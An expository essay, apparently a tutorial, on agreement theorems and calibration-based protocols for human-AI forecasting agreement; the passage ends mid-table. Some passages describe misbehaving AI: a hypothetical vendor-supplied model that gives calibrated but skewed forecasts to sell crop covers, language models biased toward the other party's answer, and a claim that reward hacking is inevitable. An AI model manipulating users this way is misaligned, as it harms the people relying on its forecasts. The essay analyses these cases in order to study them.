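Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once one has the right framework. The pressure and wind forecasters could disagree before they talked because they grouped the days differently. Once their forecasts are common knowledge, both are averages over the same group of days, so they must be equal.

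The theorem doesn't show that a conversation will reach this point. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that it will if each person can distinguish only finitely many situations. The two people take turns announcing their current probabilities and updating on what they hear. Each person starts with the possible states sorted into groups they can't tell apart, and whenever they could learn from an announcement, it splits at least one of those groups. Neither person forgets anything, so split groups never rejoin, and with finitely many situations to distinguish, the splitting has to stop.

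For any number *n*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a conversation in which each person repeats the same probability, different from the other's, for *n* − 1 steps, and then the two agree. The probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by showing each other their evidence.

*Rational Dialogues* (2023) adds that any finite conversation, however strange it sounds, is rational in some context. So an observer who has only a transcript of the numbers can't tell whether the two people reasoned correctly.

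### How many messages agreement takes

Two parties reach ε-agreement when their predictions differ by at most *ε*. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) proved that such conversations need at most 1/(*δε*²) messages to reach ε-agreement with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For example, the two parties need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 messages to come within 10 percentage points of each other with at least 90% probability. This limit does not depend on how many relevant facts each of them knows.

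The proof tracks the average squared forecast. Bob takes Alice's announced forecast into account when he makes his own, so his average squared forecast exceeds hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two forecasts. If the forecasts still differ by more than *ε* with probability at least *δ*, this increase is more than *δε*². The average can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(*δε*²) such increases.

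The pressure forecaster's average squared forecast is (0.7² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.29. After hearing her forecast, the wind forecaster always gives a number 10 points above or below it, and his average squared forecast is 0.30, an increase of 0.1². For forecasters with correct probabilities, the Brier score equals the base rate minus the average squared forecast, so it falls by the same amount, from 0.21 for her to 0.20 for him. For a yes-or-no event, the score starts at no more than 0.25, which reduces the limit from 1,000 messages to 250.

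The direction of the next change is unpredictable. After saying 70%, the pressure forecaster thinks replies of 60% and 80% are equally likely, so she expects the reply to average 70%, her own estimate. Any two such parties should expect the other's reply to match their own estimate on average. If Bob gives a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice answers 90%, she should expect his next estimate to average 90%. Human arguments rarely go like this. Aaronson (2015) points out in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that we can usually predict that a friend who is more liberal than we are will still be more liberal after hearing our opinion.

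Aaronson shows that instead of exact probabilities, the parties can announce only "high", "medium" or "low", compared with what an outsider who shared their prior would expect, though the bound then has a larger constant. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that if the parties instead announce which action they think best, reaching agreement can take arbitrarily many bits, even for problems that a short exchange could solve.

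Aaronson calculates the probability of agreement from the shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the parties may fail to agree far more often than they expect. They may also agree on a poor forecast. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists questions that his result leaves open, including when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

### What the computation costs

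The number of messages doesn't measure the computation needed to compose them. If *n* yes-or-no facts describe the world, a prior has to cover 2ⁿ possible states, which is infeasible for 10,000 facts.

Aaronson therefore designed a protocol for parties with limited computing power. They can calculate the quantity in question for any given state, and they can draw random states that fit what either of them might know. Alice samples situations that Bob could be in, then for each one samples situations that Bob would think she could be in, and so on, with one level for every message. Both also add a little random noise to their announcements, because without it a tiny error in an estimate near a threshold could change the message. A referee with unlimited computing power who saw their evidence and the transcript could hardly distinguish them from perfect Bayesians.

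The number of steps doesn't depend on *n*, but it grows exponentially with 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶). For *ε* = *δ* = ½, which requires the parties to come within 50 percentage points of each other only half the time, Aaronson's bound is more than 2^36,864 steps, a number with 11,098 digits. He expected later work to reduce the bound, and noted that it assumes the parties cannot directly sample situations that fit the conversation so far, which people with experience of earlier conversations can probably do to some extent.

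### The assumptions applied to a doctor and a model

The theorem assumes honest reports, correct updating and a common prior. We can check whether each assumption holds for the doctor and the AI model that assess a patient's risk of sepsis.

Honest reports are the easiest to encourage. The doctor may raise her estimate out of caution, as doctors may have done with pneumonia, and the probability a model writes may differ from the one implied by its next-word probabilities. But the hospital can encourage honesty by scoring both the doctor and the model with a proper scoring rule.

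Neither the human nor the AI model updates correctly. Aumann mentioned the systematic biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found, and Tversky's suggestion that people disregard unpleasant information. The language models in Nel's study were all overconfident. These failures show up in a record of forecasts and outcomes, and recalibration can correct some of them.

The parties must also know a great deal about each other. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem omits, including that it is common knowledge which prior the parties share and that both update on it correctly. Bob could rule out morning 3 only because he knew what Alice would have said on that morning. The doctor would likewise have to know what the model would have predicted for every patient this one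 might be.

Aumann gives an example in which two people toss a coin of unknown bias and start by considering every bias equally likely. One sees three heads and a tail, the other sees one head and three tails, and they announce probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for heads on the next toss. Someone who had seen only one toss, a head, would also announce 2/3, so to decide how far to revise their own probability, each person needs a probability for how many tosses the other saw. The common prior therefore has to include probabilities for the other person's evidence as well as for the coin's bias.

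The common prior is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose two forecasters both see the pressure falling, and each knows that the other sees it. One started out believing that falling pressure means an 80% chance of rain, and the other believed 60%. Both are honest and update perfectly, but neither will ever change the other's forecast, because each can explain the gap by their different priors. A hospital can reward honesty and correct miscalibration, but it can't check for a common prior, because it has no record of what anyone believed before they had any evidence.

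The economist John Harsanyi defended the common prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. But they may disagree because they suspect each other of reasoning badly, even if they share a prior.

Aaronson describes another defence of the common prior, from Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If a teacher or a career caused two people's priors to differ, we can go back to a time before that influence, when their priors were the same, and treat the later difference as the result of different experiences. If we keep going back, we eventually reach their genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion they would not have held with different genes.

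The argument for a common prior is weaker for a doctor and a model. If we trace their beliefs back, we reach an infant and a network of random numbers, and the two never had the same beliefs. We can still ask why either should favour its own starting point, but that only gives them a reason to share a prior, and the theorem applies only if they actually share one.

### Agreement without a common prior

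Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, set out to analyse how long people and AI systems would take to agree. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), lets them start from different priors. It considers *N* parties who have to agree on *M* quantities, such as how helpful or how harmful a response is, each of which depends on which of *D* possible states is the true one. Ignoring constants, they need at most

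*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²)

messages. They first exchange estimates until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's procedure. The first stage produces the term with *D*. In the worst case, each round of messages splits only one group of states for one party, and separating *D* states takes up to *D* − 1 splits.

For one doctor, one model and one probability, the first term is 4*D*. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a patient, *D* is 2³⁰, or about a billion, so the first stage could take more than 4 billion messages.

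Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with all human values is intractable. He also concludes that reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what people wanted, is inevitable when the number of states is large and computation is limited. He recommends choosing a small set of objectives and concentrating checks on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous. He repeated these conclusions in a June 2026 talk.

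The formula gives how much communication one method needs, so its dependence on *D* need not apply to others. Nayebi's lower bound for all methods, *MN*² log(1/*ε*) bits, does not contain *D*. The number of states, *D*, appears in a lower bound only for methods that first construct a common prior using a particular set of equations, and in which each bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor. The dependence on *D* therefore comes from making the parties settle on a prior for every state before they agree on the question they care about. If they already share a prior, the term with *D* disappears.

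The conclusion about human values depends on *M* instead. The lower bound shows that some sets of objectives require separate communication for each objective, but overlapping objectives might need less. The argument about reward hacking relies partly on a case where the parties have different priors about a very rare state and can find it only by random sampling, but a doctor who knows which rare complication to ask about doesn't have to wait for it to appear in a sample.

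Nayebi also extends Aaronson's protocol for limited computation. For two parties with a common prior and *ε* = *δ* = ½, his bound is about 10 to the power of 19 trillion steps, far more than Aaronson's 2^36,864 for essentially the same case. Both are upper bounds on the number of steps sampling methods need, and the large gap between them suggests that neither is a good guide to how many steps the fastest method would take.

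Some of Nayebi's assumptions make agreement easier than it would be in practice, such as that everyone knows which states everyone else can tell apart. He argues that if agreement is hard even then, it must be harder for real people and AI systems. This follows only if they are trying to do the same thing as the agents in his analysis. A doctor and a model don't need a shared prior over a billion possible patients to reach similar predictions for the patients the doctor actually sees. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces that prior with calibration conditions that a hospital could check.

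## How calibrated predictions bring a human and a model to agreement

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth describe a conversation that a doctor and a model could have about every patient, or a weather forecaster and a model every evening. For the weather, it works like this:

1. The model and the human each see their own evidence about tomorrow.
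2. The model gives a probability of rain.
3. The human replies with a probability, which may take the model's into account.
4. They continue to take turns until one gives a number within *ε* of the other's last number.
5. The next day both learn whether it rained, and they start again.

The human and the model exchange only probabilities. In an example from the tutorial by Collina and colleagues, a doctor and a model give successive estimates of 10%, 95%, 35%, 68% and 65% for a patient's risk of sepsis. If *ε* is 0.05, the conversation ends there, because the last two estimates differ by only 3 percentage points.

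The human and the model must each be calibrated in a way that takes the other's forecasts into account, but neither needs a prior or has to know how the other reasons.

### Conversation calibration

Ordinary calibration is not enough, because a human whose forecasts are calibrated overall can still make the model's forecast worse when she replies to it. Suppose she forecasts a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, and it rains on 70 of them. On 50 of the 100 days, the model had just forecast 40%, and it rained on 25. On the other 50, the model had forecast 90%, and it rained on 45. It therefore rained on 50% of the days when the model forecast 40%, so on those days the model was 10 points too low and she was 20 points too high.

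Conversation calibration rules this out. It requires each party's forecasts in every round to be calibrated given the forecast that the other party has just made. To check the human, we take all the days on which the conversation reached a particular round, the model had just said *p*, and she replied *q*. It should have rained on a share *q* of those days. In symbols,

E[ *q* − *y* | human says *q* in round *k*, model said *p* in round *k* − 1 ] = 0

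for every round *k* in which she speaks and every pair of values *p* and *q*. The condition for the model is the same with the roles reversed.

The condition requires predictions to be calibrated given only the previous message. A perfect Bayesian would be calibrated given the whole conversation, but a realistic record would have too little data to check that. If each message can take ten different values, there are a million possible six-message conversations, but only 100 possible combinations of the last two messages.

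Even these combinations are too many if the other party never repeats a forecast, so the formal definition groups those forecasts into bins. It also measures the remaining error by the distance to calibration, which a forecaster can reduce faster than the expected calibration error.

### Why a disagreement lowers the error

If the human is conversation calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days when the model forecasts 40% and she replies with 70%. Over 100 such days, the squared errors of the model's forecasts add up to 70 × 0.36 + 30 × 0.16 = 30, or 0.30 a day. Hers add up to 70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49 = 21, or 0.21 a day. Her reply lowers the Brier score by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between the two forecasts.

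The same is true of any pair of forecasts. If the model says *p*, she replies *q*, and it rains on a fraction *q* of those days, the model's average squared error is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) and hers is *q*(1 − *q*), which is lower by (*p* − *q*)². Her forecasts are better on average but not every day. On the 30 dry days, her 70% was worse than the model's forecast.

The model then replies with a new forecast. If the model is also conversation calibrated, this forecast improves on hers by the square of the new gap. Each message therefore makes the forecasts more accurate while they remain far apart. This can't continue forever, because the Brier score can't fall below zero.

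We can bound the number of rounds by tracking the average score over all days. A day on which the parties have already agreed keeps its last forecast. Suppose after some round they still disagree by more than *ε* on more than a fraction *δ* of all days. The latest forecasts lowered the score by more than *ε*² on average over those days and did not raise it over the rest, so the overall score fell by more than *ε*²*δ*. Since the overall score started at no more than 1, there are fewer than 1/(*ε*²*δ*) such rounds. *Collaborative Prediction via Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Goel, 2025) presents this bound as the largest possible error divided by the smallest drop per round.

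The resulting theorem is that if both parties are conversation calibrated, they agree within *ε* after at most about 1/(*ε*²*δ*) rounds on all but a fraction *δ* of days. Aaronson's limit for two Bayesians has the same form, but his *δ* is a probability calculated from their shared prior, while here *δ* is a fraction of actual days. For *ε* = *δ* = 0.1, the limit is again 1,000 rounds, or about 250 for a yes-or-no event.

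The proof also shows that talking does no harm on average, because the Brier score of the final forecasts is at least as good as that of the model's first forecasts and that of the human's first replies. If the human and the model still differ by more than 10 points on more than 10% of days after 100 rounds, the conversations have already lowered the score by about 0.1, which is a large improvement.

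### A short conversation about the hills

Suppose an AI model makes the same forecasts as forecaster A, and the farmer who can see the hills replies to it. They want their forecasts to be within 10 percentage points of each other. On 50 of the 100 days, the model says 20%. The farmer has learned from experience that after this forecast it rains on 60% of the mornings with clouds over the hills and 10% of the clear ones, so he replies 60% on the 10 cloudy days and 10% on the 40 clear ones.

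On the clear mornings the two forecasts are 10 points apart, which is close enough to end the conversation. On the cloudy mornings the model's next forecast matches the farmer's 60%, because its record shows that it rains 60% of the time when the farmer gives that answer. On the other 50 days the farmer has nothing to add and repeats the model's forecast.

The Brier score falls from 0.178 to 0.158, the same improvement A could have made by forecasting separately for cloudy and clear mornings. No conversation lasts longer than three messages. The farmer never tells the model about the hills and never finds out what its instruments measure.

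### What the limits mean in practice

The limit on rounds assumes that both parties are already calibrated. If they have to learn calibration as they go, the algorithm in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* needs a number of days that grows like 1/(*ε*⁶*δ*³), the cube of the number of rounds. These are the figures without constant factors:

| *ε* and *δ* | Rounds | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 2 million |
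| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 512 billion |

A billion days is about 2.7 million years, and the constants in the proof raise the figure to about 14 trillion days. A "day" can be any case with its own outcome, but a hospital network that used the protocol for 10,000 patients a day would still need 274 years to reach a billion cases.

The number of days is so large because each round guarantees only a small improvement. For *ε* = *δ* = 0.1, each round has to lower the Brier score by only 0.001, so calibration errors must be smaller than that or they could cancel the improvement. The algorithm therefore needs about 1,000 bins for the other party's forecasts, each 0.001 wide. Over *n* days in a bin, it can reduce the average distance to calibration to about 1/√*n*, which is 0.001 after a million days. With a million days in each of the 1,000 bins, the total is a billion days.

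These worst-case limits hold for any evidence and any weather. They don't predict how long a typical conversation will take. The score can fall only as far as the parties' combined evidence allows, which was 0.02 in the example of the hills. Dividing that by 0.001 gives a limit of 20 rounds instead of 1,000, and the actual conversations took two or three.

Few people would exchange even 20 messages about tomorrow's rain. If the parties stop after ten, the proof gives only a weak guarantee in the worst case for a yes-or-no event, that they will still be more than 20 points apart on no more than 78% of days. The bound falls below 6% if their combined evidence could improve the first forecast's score by only 0.02. Stopping early preserves the gains in accuracy, since every message from a conversation-calibrated party is at least as accurate on average as the message before it.

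### Exchanging recommendations instead of probabilities

In another version of the protocol, the human and the model exchange only the actions they recommend. A doctor, for example, may find it easier to say "give antibiotics" than to put a number on her opinion. Both parties must know the human's payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. They agree when, by each party's own forecast, the other's recommended action has an expected payoff within *ε* of the best action's.

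The calibration condition now requires each party's forecasts to be right on average over the days with a given pair of recommendations, its own and the one the other party has just made. This combines decision calibration with looking back one message.

On a cloudy morning, the model gives rain a 20% chance and recommends leaving the crop uncovered. The farmer thinks the chance is 60% and recommends covering it. By his forecast, covering the crop costs 25 and leaving it uncovered costs 60 on average, a difference of 35, or 0.35 on the scale from 0 to 1. If his forecasts are right on average over such days, following his recommendation instead of the model's actually raises the average payoff by 0.35.

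In general, each disagreement raises the payoff by more than *ε*. If the parties still disagree on more than a fraction *δ* of days, the average payoff rises by more than *εδ* in that round. The average payoff can't exceed 1, so this can happen in at most about 1/(*εδ*) rounds, or 100 for *ε* = *δ* = 0.1. This limit is lower than the one for probabilities because the payoff rises by the size of the disagreement, while the Brier score falls only by the square of that size.

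This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes. If the parties instead exchanged a probability for each of 12 classes of rainfall, their limit would be 12 times as high, or 12,000 rounds. The number of days needed for learning also depends less on *ε* and *δ*, growing like 1/(*ε*²*δ*²), but it is multiplied by the cube of the number of outcomes and the fifth power of the number of actions. Before constant factors, the formula gives about 2.6 million days for two outcomes and two actions, and about 8 billion for two outcomes and ten actions.

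Recommendations also carry less information than probabilities. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, restated here as a bet on the weather. Alice has two instruments and Bob has one. Alice's first reading implies a 70% chance of rain. Bob's reading lowers it to 55%. Alice's second reading is informative only to someone who knows Bob's, and then it lowers the chance to 45%. If they exchange probabilities, they say 70%, 55% and 45%, and bet on a dry day.

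If they exchange only bets, Alice says "rain" and Bob, at 55%, also says "rain". He would have said so whatever his instrument showed, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and can't use her second instrument. They immediately agree on the wrong bet. In a quarter of all cases in this example, exchanging bets leads to a worse decision than exchanging probabilities.

The parties can also stop too early when they exchange probabilities. If Alice and Bob had accepted agreement within 20 points, they would have stopped at 55%, one message before the forecast that reverses their bet. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* defines lasting agreement as agreement on an action that no further message would change. In some games, reaching lasting agreement takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of different observations each party could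 make. This is consistent with the limit of 100 rounds, because under that limit a day counts as settled the first time the parties agree.

### Converting an existing model

A hospital that already has a good model can keep it. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* includes a program called Converse that turns any model into one that meets the condition, whatever the human does. Converse uses the old model's forecast, unchanged, as the first forecast in each conversation. For later rounds, it keeps a separate record for each combination of round and bin of human forecasts. One record might cover the days when the human's forecast in round 2 was between 70% and 80%. Each record has its own copy of a simple online calibration algorithm, which uses only past forecasts and outcomes.

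Suppose it has rained on half of the days in that record. The next time the human says 75% in round 2, Converse replies with about 50%, which corrects her overconfidence without using that day's weather data.

The method's weakness is that Converse never uses the model's evidence again after the first round. If the human is conversation calibrated and the frequencies are stable, it has rained on about 75% of the days when she said 75%, so Converse will reply with about 75%. They agree at the third message, and if any evidence was combined, she did it. A chatbot that repeated every forecast she made would also meet the condition of conversation calibration, as long as she was calibrated. The condition ensures that a reply does no harm, but it doesn't require the reply to add anything. Goel describes a stricter condition that also tests the model's replies against its own evidence.

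### Bayesians meet the condition automatically

A Bayesian with a correct prior is automatically conversation calibrated if she knows how the other party chooses its messages. To prove this, suppose that just before she announces a forecast of 70%, someone discards the day's outcome and draws a new one, with a 70% chance of rain. Since 70% is the correct probability given everything she has seen, the redraw doesn't change how often any combination of conversation and outcome occurs. We can therefore treat every outcome as if it were drawn from her latest forecast, so her errors average out over any large group of days chosen by what the two parties said.

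This resembles Dawid's theorem, in which the forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated, even when her prior is wrong. Here she really will be calibrated, but her prior must match the process that produces the weather.

The result also gives a guarantee for a single conversation. Suppose two Bayesians share a correct prior, and each day is an independent draw from it. Earlier days teach them nothing, so every conversation has the same chance of being long. If at least 90% of conversations in an endless series are short, any particular one has at least a 90% chance of being short. With the allowances made in the proof, the two Bayesians need at most 3/(*ε*²*δ*) messages, or 3,000 for *ε* = *δ* = 0.1. This matches Aaronson's result except for the constant, so Bayesian agreement is a special case of the new theorem. The theorem also covers people who are not Bayesians, such as the farmer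 who learned about the hills by counting.

### More than two parties

A hospital might want a model, a doctor and several specialists to agree. The protocol works if one party acts as a hub, and the hub and each of the other parties are conversation calibrated with respect to each other. The other parties don't need to be calibrated with respect to one another. Once everyone is within *ε*/2 of the hub, any two of them are within *ε* of each other.

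The model can be the hub, because a modified version of Converse makes it meet all the conditions at once. It only needs to be calibrated given each person's forecast separately. With four people and ten bins, that involves 40 groups of days, while calibration given all four forecasts together would involve 10,000.

Agreement takes longer with more parties because the disagreements may be spread among them. On any day without agreement, at least one person is more than *ε*/2 from the hub, but it could be a different person each day. With *n* parties, the most frequent dissenter may account for only 1/(*n* − 1) of the disagreements. Each turn around the table is then guaranteed to improve the score by only that fraction of the usual amount, so the limit on the number of turns grows in proportion to *n* − 1. The number of days required for the algorithm's learning guarantee grows much faster.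 For *ε* = *δ* = 0.1, it is about 10¹⁸ × *n*⁶, before other factors.

### If only one party is calibrated

A party's calibration ensures only that its own reply is at least as accurate as the other party's last message. If the human is conversation calibrated but the model ignores her predictions, the model may predict 40%, receive her prediction of 70%, and predict 40% again. She is right to repeat 70%. The Brier score alternates between 0.30 for the model's predictions and 0.21 for hers, and the two never agree. She can still end with the more accurate prediction by stopping the conversation after one of her own messages.

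The human's later replies may even be less accurate than her first. In round 4 she only has to improve on the model's forecast from round 3, which could be much worse than her own forecast from round 2. This can't happen when both parties are calibrated, because the model's reply is then at least as accurate as hers.

A hospital can test both parties, but it needs a lot of data. If each party uses ten forecast values, there are 100 pairs to check in every round. If 1,000 conversations reach a round and spread evenly over the pairs, each pair has ten patients, and the standard error for a 50% forecast is about 16 percentage points. Fewer conversations reach the later rounds, so those are harder to check.

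Doctors don't keep such records in their heads. The hospital could also run Converse on the doctor's side, replacing her later estimates with corrected ones, and the theorem would then apply. But the agreement would be between two calibration programs, and the doctor might not believe the resulting number.

Language models have their own ways of breaking the condition. Shi and colleagues describe a model that is overconfident and also pulled towards whatever the other party has just said. If *p* is the correct forecast and *r* is the other party's last one, the model reports

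½ + *c*(*p* − ½) + *λ*(*r* − ½).

A value of *c* above 1 means overconfidence, and *λ* is the strength of the pull. For example, suppose *c* = 1.5, *λ* = 0.5, and the evidence supports 70%. The model reports 75% if the other party has just said 40%, and 85% if the other party has just said 60%.

This distortion can be corrected because it is consistent. On days when the other party said 40% and the model reported 75%, it rained 70% of the time, so a program that has learned this can replace 75% with 70%. Shi and colleagues prove that this correction recovers the correct forecasts in their example if different correct forecasts always lead to different reports. The correction fails if *c* is 0, because the report then depends only on what the other party said.

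*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a protocol that requires weaker assumptions about the human. The two sides exchange sets of possible answers instead of single probabilities, and the human decides when to stop. The method makes no assumption about how the human revises their set after hearing from the AI.

### Repeated cases and visible outcomes

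The theorem limits how often the parties fail to agree over a long series of days, but it doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular day. With *δ* = 0.1, they may fail to agree on up to 10% of cases, and these cases need not be random. If 5% of patients have an unusual disease, the doctor and the model could disagree about every one of them without violating the theorem.

A one-off question has no past record to learn calibration from. The guarantee for a single conversation applies only to Bayesians who share a correct prior, an assumption the protocol was meant to avoid. Old records can help when new cases resemble the old ones. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) gives a simpler version of its protocol for a batch of cases drawn independently from the same distribution.

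Both parties must also see the outcomes, which treatment can change. If antibiotics often prevent sepsis in high-risk patients, the calibrated forecast of sepsis for those patients will be low, because it describes what happens under the usual treatment. A doctor who withheld antibiotics because of the low forecast would make a serious mistake, even though both parties had passed every check.

### Parties with their own aims

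The protocol assumes good faith, which calibration doesn't guarantee. Suppose a company that sells crop covers also supplies the farmer's model. The model can correctly predict a 10% chance of rain on 60 of the next 100 days and a 60% chance on the other 40. If it reported these probabilities, the farmer would cover his crop on the 40 rainier days, at a total cost of 1,000, and lose about 600 to rain on the other 60.

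Instead, the model predicts a 30% chance of rain every day. It rains on about 6 + 24 = 30 of the 100 days, so the model is calibrated. The farmer covers his crop whenever the chance is above 25%, so he now covers it every day and pays 2,500. The company sells 100 days of cover instead of 40. If the farmer has no evidence of his own, he replies 30%, so the two agree at once, and both are conversation calibrated.

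Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether competition between models could solve this problem. In one of their examples, a doctor consults several models. Each model's objective favours good treatment, but also one drug company's products. Because an extra sale for one company is a lost sale for another, these biases cancel when we average the models' objectives.

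The main assumption is that some weighted average of the models' payoffs, plus a constant, is within *η* of the user's own payoff for every action and outcome. In an equilibrium, no provider could do better by changing only its own model. If a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to her best action, then in every equilibrium she gets within 2*η* of the payoff she would get with that model.

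To see why, suppose one provider switched to the model that would help the user most. She could ignore the others and get the payoff of a perfectly aligned model. She would choose the same best action whichever provider switched. In equilibrium no provider gains from switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs can't rise. This average is within *η* of the user's payoff both before and after the switch, so her payoff can't rise by more than 2*η*. Her equilibrium payoff is therefore within 2*η* of what a perfectly aligned model would give her.

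One test used 100 rewordings of a prompt that asked a language model to rate films. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted average of the model's ratings had a squared error about 71% lower than the best single rewording. This supports the idea that a mixture can be closer to people's preferences than any one model. But rewordings of a prompt are a mild form of misalignment, and no weighting removes a bias that all the models share. For example, if every company profits when farmers buy covers, competition between their models won't protect the farmer from a shared bias toward recommending covers.

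The theorem also brings back many of the assumptions that conversation calibration had removed. It assumes that the user and the models share a known prior, that the user draws correct conclusions from everything the models tell her, and that the providers reach an equilibrium, which may be very hard to compute. Providers must also commit to fixed models before the conversations begin. So far, none of the results covers ordinary users dealing with dishonest parties.

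### Disagreements about values

Two doctors can give the same probabilities for every result of an operation and still disagree about whether to perform it. One may care more about prolonging the patient's life and the other about avoiding pain. Testing their forecasts against outcomes can't settle this disagreement, because they made the same forecasts.

The version of the protocol in which the human and the model exchange recommendations avoids this problem by having the model adopt the human's payoffs, so the two can disagree only about facts. The work on competing models also assumes one set of payoffs for its user and leaves the case of many users with different values for later research.

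One could replace a question of value with one whose answer can be observed, such as whether a panel of patients will approve of a decision. A doctor and a model could then exchange probabilities of approval, learn the panel's verdict, and become calibrated. They would agree on what the panel would probably think, but they could still disagree about whether the panel was right.

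## When the agreed prediction uses what both parties know

Suppose a weather station has two lights, each turned on or off by its own fair coin toss, and it rains the next day when exactly one is on. A farmer sees one light, and his AI model receives data only from the other. Whether his light is on or off, rain and no rain are equally likely, because he doesn't know the state of the other light. He therefore forecasts a 50% chance of rain, and the model forecasts 50% for the same reason. They agree at once, and both are calibrated, even given each other's forecast. Their Brier score is 0.25, but someone who saw both lights would predict every day correctly and score 0.

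Talking for longer wouldn't help. The farmer would say 50% whether his light was on or off, so the model learns nothing about the light from his forecast. Goel uses this example, as do Collina and colleagues, to show that agreement does not guarantee information aggregation, which means reaching a prediction as good as one made from both parties' combined evidence.

The pressure and wind forecasters did agree on a prediction that used what both of them knew. Each instrument was informative on its own, so each forecast revealed what that forecaster's instrument showed.

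The failure with the lights depends on the model's light being on exactly half the time. If it were on 60% of the time, the farmer would say 40% when his own light was on and 60% when it was off. The model could then work out whether his light was on and reply with 0% or 100%. But if the model's light were on 51% of the time, the farmer's forecasts would be 49% and 51%. Parties who rounded to the nearest 10 points would say 50% in both cases. Measuring a frequency near 50% with a standard error of half a percentage point also takes 10,000 days.

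### The weak-learning condition

*Collaborative Prediction* gives a condition that excludes such cases, called weak learning. It involves three collections of forecasting rules: those that use only the human's evidence, those that use only the model's, and joint rules that use both. The condition requires that whenever some joint rule has a better Brier score than the best constant forecast, some rule using one party's evidence alone also beats the constant forecast, even if only slightly. If the joint rule's advantage is *γ*, the single party's advantage must be at least *w*(*γ*), where *w* is a fixed function that is positive whenever *γ* is.

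The lights example violates the condition, because the joint rule improves the score by 0.25 and neither party can improve it alone. Pressure and wind together improve the score by 0.05, while pressure alone improves it by 0.04 and wind alone by 0.01.

The condition has to hold for every possible pattern of evidence and weather, not only these two. Bounded linear rules satisfy it. So does any collection of joint rules that each add a bounded function of the human's evidence to a bounded function of the model's, provided that each party may also shrink its function and add a constant. To prove this, let *b* be the base rate, and suppose a joint rule *b* + *r* beats the constant forecast *b* by *γ*.

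1. Expanding the squares shows that the advantage is 2E[*r*(*y* − *b*)] − E[*r*²]. The last term only reduces it, so E[*r*(*y* − *b*)] is at least *γ*/2.
2. Apart from a constant, *r* is the sum of a function *f* of the human's evidence and a function *g* of the model's. The constant contributes nothing, because *y* − *b* averages zero. So either E[*f*(*y* − *b*)] or E[*g*(*y* − *b*)] is at least *γ*/4. Suppose it is the one with *f*.
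3. The human can forecast *b* + *af* for a small number *a*. If *f* never exceeds *C* in size, her advantage is at least *aγ*/2 − *a*²*C*². Choosing *a* = *γ*/(4*C*²) makes this *γ*²/(16*C*²).

With *C* = ½, the guaranteed advantage for pressure and wind is only 0.05²/4, or about 0.0006, although the pressure forecaster's actual advantage is 0.04. The paper proves that the square cannot be avoided in general.

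### Conversation swap regret

The parties also have to use their evidence, because a party can be conversation calibrated and still ignore it. Suppose the farmer who can see the hills repeats the model's forecast of 20% on all 50 days. If it rains on 10 of them, he is calibrated given the model's forecast. But he could have said 60% on the cloudy mornings and 10% on the clear ones, which would have lowered his Brier score over the 50 days from 0.16 to 0.12.

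Regret is the amount by which another rule would have done better. A party has no conversation swap regret if no rule in its collection would have done better on the days with a given pair of forecasts. If the other party has just said *p* and this party replies *q*, then

Σ (*q* − *y*)² ≤ Σ (*h*(*x*) − *y*)²

over all such days, for every rule *h* that uses the party's own evidence *x*. Conversation calibration only compares *q* with other constant forecasts. Since the collection includes the constant forecasts, a party without conversation swap regret is also conversation calibrated.

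The Converse program uses the model's own evidence only in the first round, so it fails this stricter test whenever that evidence could still improve a later reply. *Collaborative Prediction* replaces it with a program that keeps similar records but also learns from the party's own evidence in every round. Efficient algorithms of this kind exist for bounded linear rules.

Suppose the conversations reach a round in which the two parties' forecasts match every day. Take the days on which they both say 70%. No rule that uses only the human's evidence or only the model's evidence beats 70% on those days, so by the weak-learning condition, no joint rule does either. The same holds for every other forecast value, so the agreed forecasts are at least as accurate as the best joint rule, although neither party saw the other's evidence. The condition has to hold for every pattern because the days with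 a forecast of 70% may look quite different from the rest.

In practice the forecasts only come close to each other. The paper proves that if the parties exchange *K* messages a day, then in at least one round the forecasts differ from the previous ones by *ε* or more on at most a fraction 1/(2*Kε*²) of days, apart from errors in learning. With 1,000 messages and *ε* = 0.1, that is 5% of days. The final forecasts are then at most slightly less accurate than those from that round.

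### A conversation that no formula can replace

Suppose Bob reads a barometer whose zero point drifts from day to day. The reading equals the day's drift, plus 1 if rain is coming. The drift is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it rains on half of all days, whatever the drift. Alice knows the drift but can't see the reading. They could predict the weather perfectly by subtracting the drift from the reading, but they exchange only probabilities, starting with Alice.

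| Drift | Reading | Weather | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | dry | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
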